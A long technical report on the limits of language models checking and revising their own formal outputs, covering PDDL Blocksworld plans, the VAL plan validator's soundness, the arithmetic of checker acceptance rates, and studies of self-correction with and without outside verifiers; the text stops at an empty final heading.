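# Limits of language models verifying and correcting their own formal outputs

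## What it means to check a plan, a program or a formal model

Large language models now produce formal text, such as a plan for a robot arm, a computer program, a mathematical statement that a proof checker can read, or a world model, which describes a situation's states, actions and consequences. Formal text must follow exact rules, and one misplaced symbol can make it wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to find the errors. An easy and popular way is to have the model reread its answer, judge it and write a new one if it finds a fault. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Some hold that a trustworthy check has to come from a program outside the model. Others think that prompting or training can make a model a good judge of its own work, or that a second, different model can do the judging.

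In this report, the generator is the model that produces the plan, program, statement or world model. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the result, and it may be the same model, another model, a program or a person.

### A planning problem small enough to check by hand

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for planning problems. It dates from 1998, and the International Planning Competition still uses it. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that can change them. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the current state counts as false.

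The classic teaching example is Blocksworld: a few blocks, a table, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The version in Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world* has four actions. With the variables renamed for readability, the action that lifts one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?below))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))
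               (not (on ?top ?below))
               (holding ?top) (clear ?below)))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The action removes the facts marked "not" in its effects from the state and adds the others. A block is clear when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. In this domain every action removes exactly the facts it requires, so the whole file fits in a short table.

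| Action | Requires, then removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

UMBC's lecture slides *PDDL and the Blocks World* include a problem in which block A stands on the table, B on A, and C on B. The goal is to reverse the tower, with A on B and B on C. The slides give a six-step plan.

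VAL is a program that checks such plans. Its authors, Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, define a plan as executable if the preconditions of each action hold in the state that the earlier actions have produced, and as valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. (Their definitions also cover actions with durations and quantities that change continuously, which Blocksworld does not need.) Checking the six-step plan is therefore bookkeeping:

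| Step | Facts required, all present | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A on table, B on A, C on B, C clear, hand empty |
| 1. Unstack C from B | C on B, C clear, hand empty | A on table, B on A, B clear, holding C |
| 2. Put down C | holding C | A and C on table, B on A, B and C clear, hand empty |
| 3. Unstack B from A | B on A, B clear, hand empty | A and C on table, A and C clear, holding B |
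| 4. Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | A and C on table, B on C, A and B clear, hand empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | C on table, B on C, B clear, holding A |
| 6. Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | C on table, B on C, A on B, A clear, hand empty |

The last state contains both goal facts, and VAL accepts.

Without step 2, the plan still reads plausibly (take C off, take B off, put B on C, and so on), but it is not executable. After the first action, the hand is holding C. The next action, unstacking B from A, requires that B is on A, that B is clear and that the hand is empty. The first two conditions hold but the third does not, so VAL rejects the plan. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that the plan failed. With its advice function switched on, it also names the condition that has to become true, here the empty hand, but the user still has to find an action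 that brings it about. A plan can also be executable and fail to reach the goal. The first four steps of the full plan can all be executed, but they leave A on the table, and VAL rejects them because the final state lacks a goal fact.

### Soundness

A checker can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. A sound verifier is a checker that never accepts an output that is wrong under the formal rules it is given.

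A sound checker can still reject correct outputs, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. When a generator can try again, though, a false rejection does much less harm than a false acceptance. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that if a proof checker wrongly rejects a proof, or runs out of time on it, one can sample more proofs until a correct one passes. Resampling doesn't repair a false acceptance, because the search stops once a proof is accepted.

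Planning researchers commonly treat VAL as sound. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, judge a model's verdicts against it. But soundness is an assumption about a large C++ program, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found cases where it was false. VAL could confuse two facts if their object names formed the same string when joined. For example, a precondition about the objects OA and OB passed when the state held only the corresponding fact about O and AOB. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this fault to build invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. The false acceptances did not show up on the competition's own problems, so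 such a fault can stay hidden for a long time.

They responded with a new validator and a machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the part of the program that reads the input files, and it relies on their own formal account of what PDDL means, so both must still be trusted. For everyday purposes, VAL is close enough to sound that the results of later comparisons with language models do not depend on these bugs.

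### Correct by the description, or faithful to the intention

The hand trace settled whether the plan is correct relative to the two files, but not whether the files accurately describe the blocks, the hand and the wishes of the person who wants the tower reversed. A formalization (a translation from an informal description into a formal language) is faithful if it accurately represents what it is meant to describe. It can be unfaithful even when every program that reads it runs without errors.

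*Planning with PDDL*, a set of lecture notes by Ewing and Greenwald (2026), contains a Blocksworld domain almost the same as the one above, except that picking up a block does not remove the fact that the block is clear. If A is on the table and the hand picks it up, the state contains both "holding A" and "A clear". Stacking x on y requires that the hand is holding x and that y is clear, and the file allows x and y to be the same block, so the hand can stack A on A. By VAL's definition, this two-step plan is a valid way to reach the goal "A on A", although no robot arm could carry it out. The six-step plan from before is valid under both versions of the domain, so a person who tested the faulty file on ordinary problems would probably see nothing wrong.

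The UMBC slides contain a more harmless error. Their stack action declares a variable called ?ob1 but then uses one called ?ob. A program can catch this without any information about blocks, because an undeclared variable breaks the rules of PDDL. The missing effect in the other file breaks none of those rules, so one can find it only by comparing the file with the world it describes.

The same distinction applies to programs and proofs. A test suite is also a formal description, though a limited one, because it only lists inputs and the outputs they should give. One task that Stroebl and colleagues examined asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution converted decimal numbers to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. The program is correct relative to those tests but wrong relative to the request, or to a longer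 test suite that includes decimals. Whether this is a false acceptance or an unfaithful description depends on which description one takes as the standard, so anyone reporting a checker's error rate needs to state that standard.

In mathematics the corresponding tool is Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. Abdulaziz and Lammich worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof system with the same design, and they explain that a bug in the many tools around the kernel can cause it to reject a proof but not to accept a false theorem. They concede that people still have to read the theorem statements to judge them. If a statement assumes that some number is both even and odd, the kernel will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion about that number.

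VAL, a test suite and the Lean kernel check only whether an output is correct relative to a description. This is often enough for a plan, because an expert wrote the domain file beforehand. The check shows much less when the generator wrote the domain file too.

### Where the feedback comes from

Checkers differ in the information they add. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside input. It may use the information it already has better, but it gains no new information. Another model adds information from its different training. A program adds the result of a computation, such as an unmet precondition reported by VAL or the output of a failed test. A person may know what the description was supposed to mean, and the person who set the task is the natural judge of faithfulness.

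The remaining source is the known answer. Feedback that uses it goes by the name of oracle feedback. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a model its own failed solution to a mathematics problem along with the correct answer, and ask it to find where the reasoning went astray. That is legitimate in training, where an answer key exists. In real use there is none, and an experiment that stops revising as soon as the answer matches the key has used oracle feedback even if the model wrote every word of the criticism. (A trap in the vocabulary: Stroebl and colleagues call a proof checker an "oracle verifier". In the terms used here it is a sound verifier, since it needs no answer key.)

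Feedback also varies in content. It may be only a verdict, or a verdict with a critique that explains it, and the verdict can be right when the critique is wrong. In one transcript printed by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly judges a twelve-step Blocksworld plan to be invalid. It says that the yellow block cannot move at step 7 because the blue block is on top of it. Tracing the plan by hand shows that the blue block is on the red one at that point and that step 7 is valid. The plan fails at step 9, which tries to pick up the red block from underneath the blue one. Scoring only the verdict would count this response as a success, but a generator that acted on the critique would try to repair step 7, which was already correct.

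### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

How much a checker improves the output depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the generator's candidates that are correct, t the rate at which the checker accepts correct candidates, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Out of all candidates, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The correct share of what gets through is therefore

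pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take 100 candidates with p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Of the 40 correct ones the checker accepts 36, and of the 60 wrong ones it accepts 18. That makes 54 acceptances, 36 of them correct, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67%. The difference, here 27 percentage points, is the verifier gain: the share of accepted outputs that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy without a checker, a measure due to Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

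The gain is positive only if t exceeds f. To see why, write the formula as odds. Before checking, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to (1 − p). After checking they are pt to (1 − p)f, which is the old odds multiplied by t/f. In the example the odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, a factor of three. If t equals f the factor is one and the checker has sorted nothing, and if t is smaller than f the accepted pile is worse than the unsorted one. A high t is thus no recommendation by itself. GPT-4 as a checker of its own Blocksworld plans had a t of 98%, but also an f of 84%, in the measurements of Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*

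A checker's overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. The checker in the worked example gives the right verdict on 78 of the 100 candidates (36 correct acceptances and 42 correct rejections). A stricter checker that accepts only 20 of the 40 correct candidates and 2 of the 60 wrong ones is also right 78 times, but 91% of what it accepts is correct, compared with 67% for the first checker. A sound verifier has an f of zero, so everything it accepts is correct for any t above zero.

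These percentages describe only what the checker accepts. A system also has to cope with the cases where it accepts nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of delivering a correct answer when the generator may draw up to N candidates and a run without any acceptance counts as a failure. Writing s for the overall acceptance rate pt + (1 − p)f, it is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

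In the example, one draw yields a correct answer 36% of the time, below the 40% the generator achieves with no checker, because the checker rejects some correct answers without replacing them. Two draws yield 53% and five yield 65%. Further draws add little, since the rate cannot exceed 67%, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. With five draws, the chance that at least one candidate is correct is 92%. The gap between 92% and 65% arises because the unsound checker does not reliably identify the correct candidate.

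All of this assumes that each new candidate is an independent draw with the same p, and that the checker's rates t and f stay constant. Real problems vary in difficulty, and that alone makes the simple calculation inaccurate. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.75 and half have p = 0.05. If the generator resamples each problem until the checker accepts something, 90% of the accepted answers to the easy problems are correct, but only 14% of those to the hard ones. The average is 52%, compared with 67% if every problem had the mean p of 0.4. Human experts who re-examined mathematics solutions for Rao and colleagues found the same pattern. When two attempts were enough to get a solution past the automatic verifier, 28% of the passed solutions were wrong, compared with 49% when it took five to eight attempts.

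Repeating a check helps less when the calls make the same mistakes. If three independent calls to a checker each falsely accept 30% of wrong answers, a majority vote of the three falsely accepts about 22%, but if every call accepts the same wrong answers, the rate stays at 30% however many calls are made. Actual checkers fall somewhere between these cases, and not obviously close to the independent one. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

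The assumption fails completely in a feedback loop. The prompt stays the same under resampling, but in a loop it includes the earlier attempts and the criticism of them, so p changes from round to round. It may rise after a message that correctly reports that the hand is not empty, and it may fall after one that reports an invented fault. False rejections also do more harm in a loop, because they prompt the generator to change a correct plan, whereas under resampling each one only requires an extra draw. The acceptance formula still holds within any single round, for that round's values of p, t and f, but values measured in the first round do not predict the outcome of the last.

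## The case that models cannot correct their own reasoning unaided

A feedback loop can raise or lower accuracy, depending largely on the criticism it uses. In early 2023, several groups had models criticize their own outputs and reported large gains.

### The loops of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it. The feedback prompt calls for comments that point to a specific passage and propose a specific change. The revision prompt contains the task, every earlier draft and all the feedback so far. Feedback and revision alternate until the feedback contains a signal to stop, for at most four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one, criticizes it as slow, and replaces the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

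Across seven tasks, the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose by about 20 percentage points on average when the models revised their outputs using their own feedback. In dialogue writing, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematical word problems, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points, because the models rarely noticed an error. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain on these problems exceeded five points only when an outside source reported which answers were wrong.

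*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduces a shorter loop called RCI. It first prompts the model to review its previous answer and find problems with it, then to improve the answer based on those problems.

Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), carries memory from one attempt to the next. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a third component writes a short note on what went wrong, and the actor tries again with the last few notes in its prompt. The method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, where a simple rule flagged attempts that repeated themselves or ran past 30 actions. It also added 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one between attempts, which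 is oracle feedback.

### The loop without the answer key

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how much of these gains would remain if nobody told the model whether it was right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* kept the three-step prompt of the earlier work, in which the model answers the question, reviews its answer and reports problems, then answers the question again using that review. They allowed at most two rounds.

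Huang and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets. To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random sample of 200 questions from each of the first two. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they first reproduced the earlier results by using the answer key to stop the correction loop as soon as an answer was right. They then removed the key and let the models decide whether to keep their answers. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

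| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
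| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 (70B), CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Without the key, accuracy was lower than that of the first answer in nineteen of the twenty results and equal to it in the other, so the decline is consistent even though some of the drops are small in absolute terms. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 91.5%, for example, is a net loss of eight questions out of 200.

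Self-correction loops sometimes worked. One problem says that a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted them twice. On review it corrected the total from $18 to $24. But on GSM8K it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Its accuracy fell much further on CommonsenseQA, probably because the wrong options are all somewhat plausible and a request to find problems suggests that the chosen one is mistaken. When a milder prompt only asked Llama-2 to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell to 58.0% after one round, compared with 43.5% when it was asked to find problems. None of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 did better than leaving the first answer alone.

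### Three faults in the earlier comparisons

RCI and Reflexion had reported gains from self-correction, but both used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a right answer could never become a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, using the key this way can raise scores substantially even without any review. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options each time the key marked it wrong, two rounds would have corrected half of its errors and raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%. The reviewing loop reached 89.7%, so guessing could account for most of that gain.

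Other comparisons gave the simpler method fewer responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers before answering again. A natural baseline for it is self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. On GSM8K, debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate used nine responses in total, and self-consistency with the same number scored 88.2%.

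The remaining fault is an unclear first prompt. In CommonGen-Hard, one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model must write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts that appear. The original first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear, whereas the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Self-correction raised the reported score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first draft scored 81.8%, and the same self-correction procedure lowered the score to 75.1%.

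### Why was the first answer not right?

Huang and colleagues also ask, more generally, why a model that can correct itself does not give the correct answer at the start. They argue that with a well-designed prompt, the first answer should already be the best the model can produce. A request to review that answer adds no facts about the problem, but it changes the prompt and may lead the model to an answer that suits the request better than the question. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) put the argument in terms of information, stating that a model rereading its own answer cannot become less uncertain about the correct one without outside input.

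That principle proves less than it seems to. In mathematics or planning, the question already determines which answers are correct, so the model lacks computation rather than information. Someone asked for two factors of 8,051 may search for a long time, but anyone shown 83 × 97 can confirm it in a minute. Checking the proposed factors is useful even though the number already determined them. A model likewise does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, and a second pass gives it more, with a complete draft to inspect. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Refine as extra computation that lets a model reconsider its answer.

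This reply shows that unaided correction is possible, but it also raises the standard of proof. If a review helps because it adds computation, it has to outperform other uses of the same computation, such as sampling more answers and voting. In the debate experiment, voting did better. Answers also have to be easier to check than to find. This is true of factoring, but judging whether an everyday question has the right answer mostly means answering it again. Newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often checking and reconsidering their steps. Much of the extra computation then goes into the first answer, which leaves less for a separate review to add.

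### Finding an error and fixing it

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and found no study that reliably showed a prompted model correcting its own answers in general tasks. Most reported successes used oracle feedback or weak first prompts. In some Self-Refine tasks, the examples in the first prompt had the wrong labels, while those in the later prompts were correct. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the weakness was in producing that feedback. They made an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

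Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured finding errors and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 for simple tasks such as sorting words, multi-step arithmetic and tracking objects that people swap. In each solution they marked the first wrong step, if there was one. In one solution, the fourth step of sorting four words omits "hypochlorite". Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. The best model tested, GPT-4, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 53% of cases.

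"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" also tested whether PaLM 2 could correct an error after being told where it was. The model discarded that step and everything after it, sampled a different step and continued from there. Depending on the task, between 18% and 44% of the wrong final answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. Knowing the location therefore helped a great deal. Still, the title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct errors, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every task even with the exact location.

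### Newer models find more errors

These figures are dated, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and PaLM 2 are all several generations old. Models have become much better at locating errors in particular. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the error-finding test of Tyen and colleagues with reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% on the five tasks, compared with between 17% and 62% for GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt.

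They also tampered with the reasoning of nine openly available models as it unfolded, for example by inserting a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The models nearly always recovered and reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", though recovery could make the reasoning much longer. But the models had already solved all the problems, and the errors came from outside. A model's own error may reflect a misunderstanding that is still there when it rereads its work, so success on planted errors probably overstates how well a model catches its own mistakes.

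Models do less well when the error is their own. Tao and colleagues had models and non-expert human annotators answer questions, then see each question again with an earlier answer and keep or change that answer. On a test of choosing which of four explanations best fits a given answer to a mathematics problem, people improved from 83% to 88% on average. The scores of the five main models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. Two newer models declined slightly, GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

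On this test, the main models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but many of the replacements were wrong too. When Tao and colleagues told a model only that its answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time, while Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large did so 17% of the time. A random choice among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. These models therefore had trouble correcting errors as well as finding them, whereas the work of Tyen and colleagues had suggested that finding them was the only weak point.

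The experiment's prompt probably makes the models look worse, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and invited the model to agree or disagree, even when the answer was its own. On a second task, rating film reviews, every model's error grew on the second pass, but a more neutral prompt removed part of that increase. Tao and colleagues' own statistics show a significant gain from revision for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events, although they write that no model gained significantly. The human results are also in tension with their general principle, because people who reread their own answers improved without outside information.

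### When to accept a revision

Even a model that corrects many of its errors can lose accuracy by revising, if it started out with few of them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes this precise. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects (the recovery rate) and h the share of right answers that it spoils (the harm rate). The change in accuracy is then

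(1 − a)r − ah.

The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones (a recovery rate of 27%) but spoiled 31 of the right ones (a harm rate of only 2.5%), for a net loss of four. About half of the reasoning texts in this run hit a length limit, so the exact rates may not carry over. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more reliable its self-criticism has to be for revision to help. For GPT-4 in 2023, with a first accuracy of 95.5%, revision would have raised accuracy only if the recovery rate had been more than 21 times the harm rate.

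Zhang examined 82 combinations of model and test, covering 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same test three years earlier. So low a starting score suggests a problem with the first prompt or with extracting the answers. If so, part of the gain reflects the weak starting point rather than corrected reasoning.

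A system could also revise selectively. Zhang trained small classifiers (gates) to predict whether a revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. In other settings, the gate blocked useful revisions. On causal inference, for example, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. The gates need labelled examples for training, and Zhang treats their results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on fresh data.

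### Are a strong model's errors harder to correct?

Strong models may also gain less from revision because their errors are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models their own wrong answers to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to check their work. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate at 94%, corrected 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 (66% accurate) corrected 27% and Claude 3 Haiku (70%) corrected 29%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, whereas weaker models often make arithmetic mistakes that a second look can fix.

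The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, which is a doubtful method in a study of whether models understand their errors. And because Li tested only wrong answers, the figures don't show how often the models would have changed right answers to wrong ones.

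Claude 3 Haiku's results fit the earlier work. It identified only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check and fix them, so some of its corrections must have come from solving the problem again rather than repairing an error it had identified.

Results on stronger models give the paradox mixed support. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, of which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest on most tasks. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 9% of its errors, the lowest share of the five. On the multiple-choice part it corrected 25%, the second highest. On SAT problems it corrected all its errors, though only 3% of its first answers were wrong.

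SAT also supplies the best evidence against the sceptical view. The task is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them only takes substitution. With no outside feedback, all five models improved:

| Model | First answer (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
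| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 |

Revision made few right answers wrong here, at most 2.1% of the total for any model. This is the pattern the factoring example predicts, and it rules out a general claim that models cannot correct themselves unaided. Across the subtasks of BBEH, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to verify, at least according to the two language models that rated them.

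Not every gain in the study reflects good judgement. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it abandoned 63% of its right answers. It had so many wrong answers that correcting 17% of them more than made up for the loss.

Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer only with the model's first answer. They did not test whether sampling fresh answers and taking a vote would have done as well with the same number of calls, so the objection about equal compute still stands. For SAT, a program of a few lines can check an answer with even less compute by substituting the values and reporting any part of the formula that fails.

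## The case from planning for a sound verifier outside the model

Planning is another task in which a program can check answers with little computation. VAL, a sound verifier, needs only the bookkeeping shown earlier, so researchers can compare its verdict on any plan with a model's. Much of this work comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which has also argued most persistently that the checker should be outside the model.

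### GPT-4 as the checker of its own plans

In October 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. They first had it write a single plan for each. Then they added a loop. In a separate prompt, they gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and asked it to check the plan and explain any fault. They sent the explanation back to the generator, which wrote a new plan. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. Finally, they ran the same loop with VAL as the checker. VAL reported either the first action that could not be executed and its unmet preconditions, or the goals that the plan failed to reach.

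GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems alone, 55% with itself as the checker and 88% with VAL. The self-checking loop took 3.5 rounds on average and the VAL loop took 4.2, so VAL's advantage did not come from many more attempts. Self-checking helped, but Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may account for some of the gain. As the checker, GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, including 38 that were invalid.

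These 38 plans are also the source of the 84% false acceptance rate quoted earlier, since 45 final plans were invalid. That rate probably overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans, because it counts only final plans. The loop stops at the first approval, so nearly every final plan is an approved one, however good the checker is. At 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 must have written about 348 plans and rejected about 248 of them along the way. If all of those were invalid, it accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate over the whole loop is between 13% and 84%.

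### Four tasks and three jobs

Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to four tasks, with 100 problems in each. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph coloring, it has to color the vertices (points) of a network with a given number of colors so that no edge (line) joins two vertices of the same color. The other two tasks are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names for its actions (such as "attack" and "feast") and facts (such as "harmony" and "province"). Both versions are equally easy for a planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

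All four tasks have a simple sound verifier. A program evaluates the expression in the Game of 24, a short program inspects every edge of a colored graph, and VAL checks the plans. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-4 solved in each condition. The loops ran for at most 15 rounds.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
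| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 unchanged prompts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, 25 unchanged prompts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three tasks. The drops of two problems in the Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld could be due to chance, but the fall from 16% to 2% in graph coloring is too large for that.

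Besides guessing an answer, a model in such a loop has to give a verdict, write a critique and use the critique. Stechly and colleagues tested these three tasks separately and got very different results. Of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, GPT-4 rejected 70, but it correctly named the first such action and its unmet preconditions for only 8. Of 40 impossible plans that GPT-4 had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained none correctly.

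Stechly and colleagues print a complete graph-coloring run that shows what such critiques do to the next attempt. The graph has 14 vertices and 17 edges, and GPT-4 must color it with three colors. The only fault in its seventh coloring is that vertices 3 and 12 share an edge and a color. Giving vertex 12 the second color would have solved the problem. The critique reports this fault, but also two conflicts between vertices that have different colors. GPT-4 then recolors most of the graph, and the eighth coloring has two faults. The run ends after 15 rounds without a solution.

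To test how well GPT-4 uses critiques, Stechly and colleagues had the sound verifier write them at three levels of detail: a verdict alone, the first error, or every error. They report very little difference between the levels, which is true of three tasks but not of Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. In the 2023 study, the same change had raised it from 74% to 86% on 50 problems. A message that the hand is not empty nearly identifies the missing action, but a message that two vertices clash doesn't show which one to recolor, or how.

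The most informative test removed the feedback entirely. GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, and the sound verifier kept the first correct answer. Accuracy was 28% in the Game of 24, 40% in graph coloring, 9% in Mystery Blocksworld and 68% in Blocksworld. Outside Blocksworld, this achieved most or all of the gain from the loop with feedback. The gain came from the verifier's ability to recognize the rare correct answer, not from sampling alone, since self-consistency with 15 answers did about as well as a single answer.

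Resending the same prompt also costs less, because the prompt does not grow with each failed attempt. With 150 attempts per problem, GPT-4 with a sound verifier solved 70% of Game of 24 problems. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same problems at a similar cost. In that method, the model proposes and rates partial expressions, and a search program selects which to pursue.

### What the error rates predict

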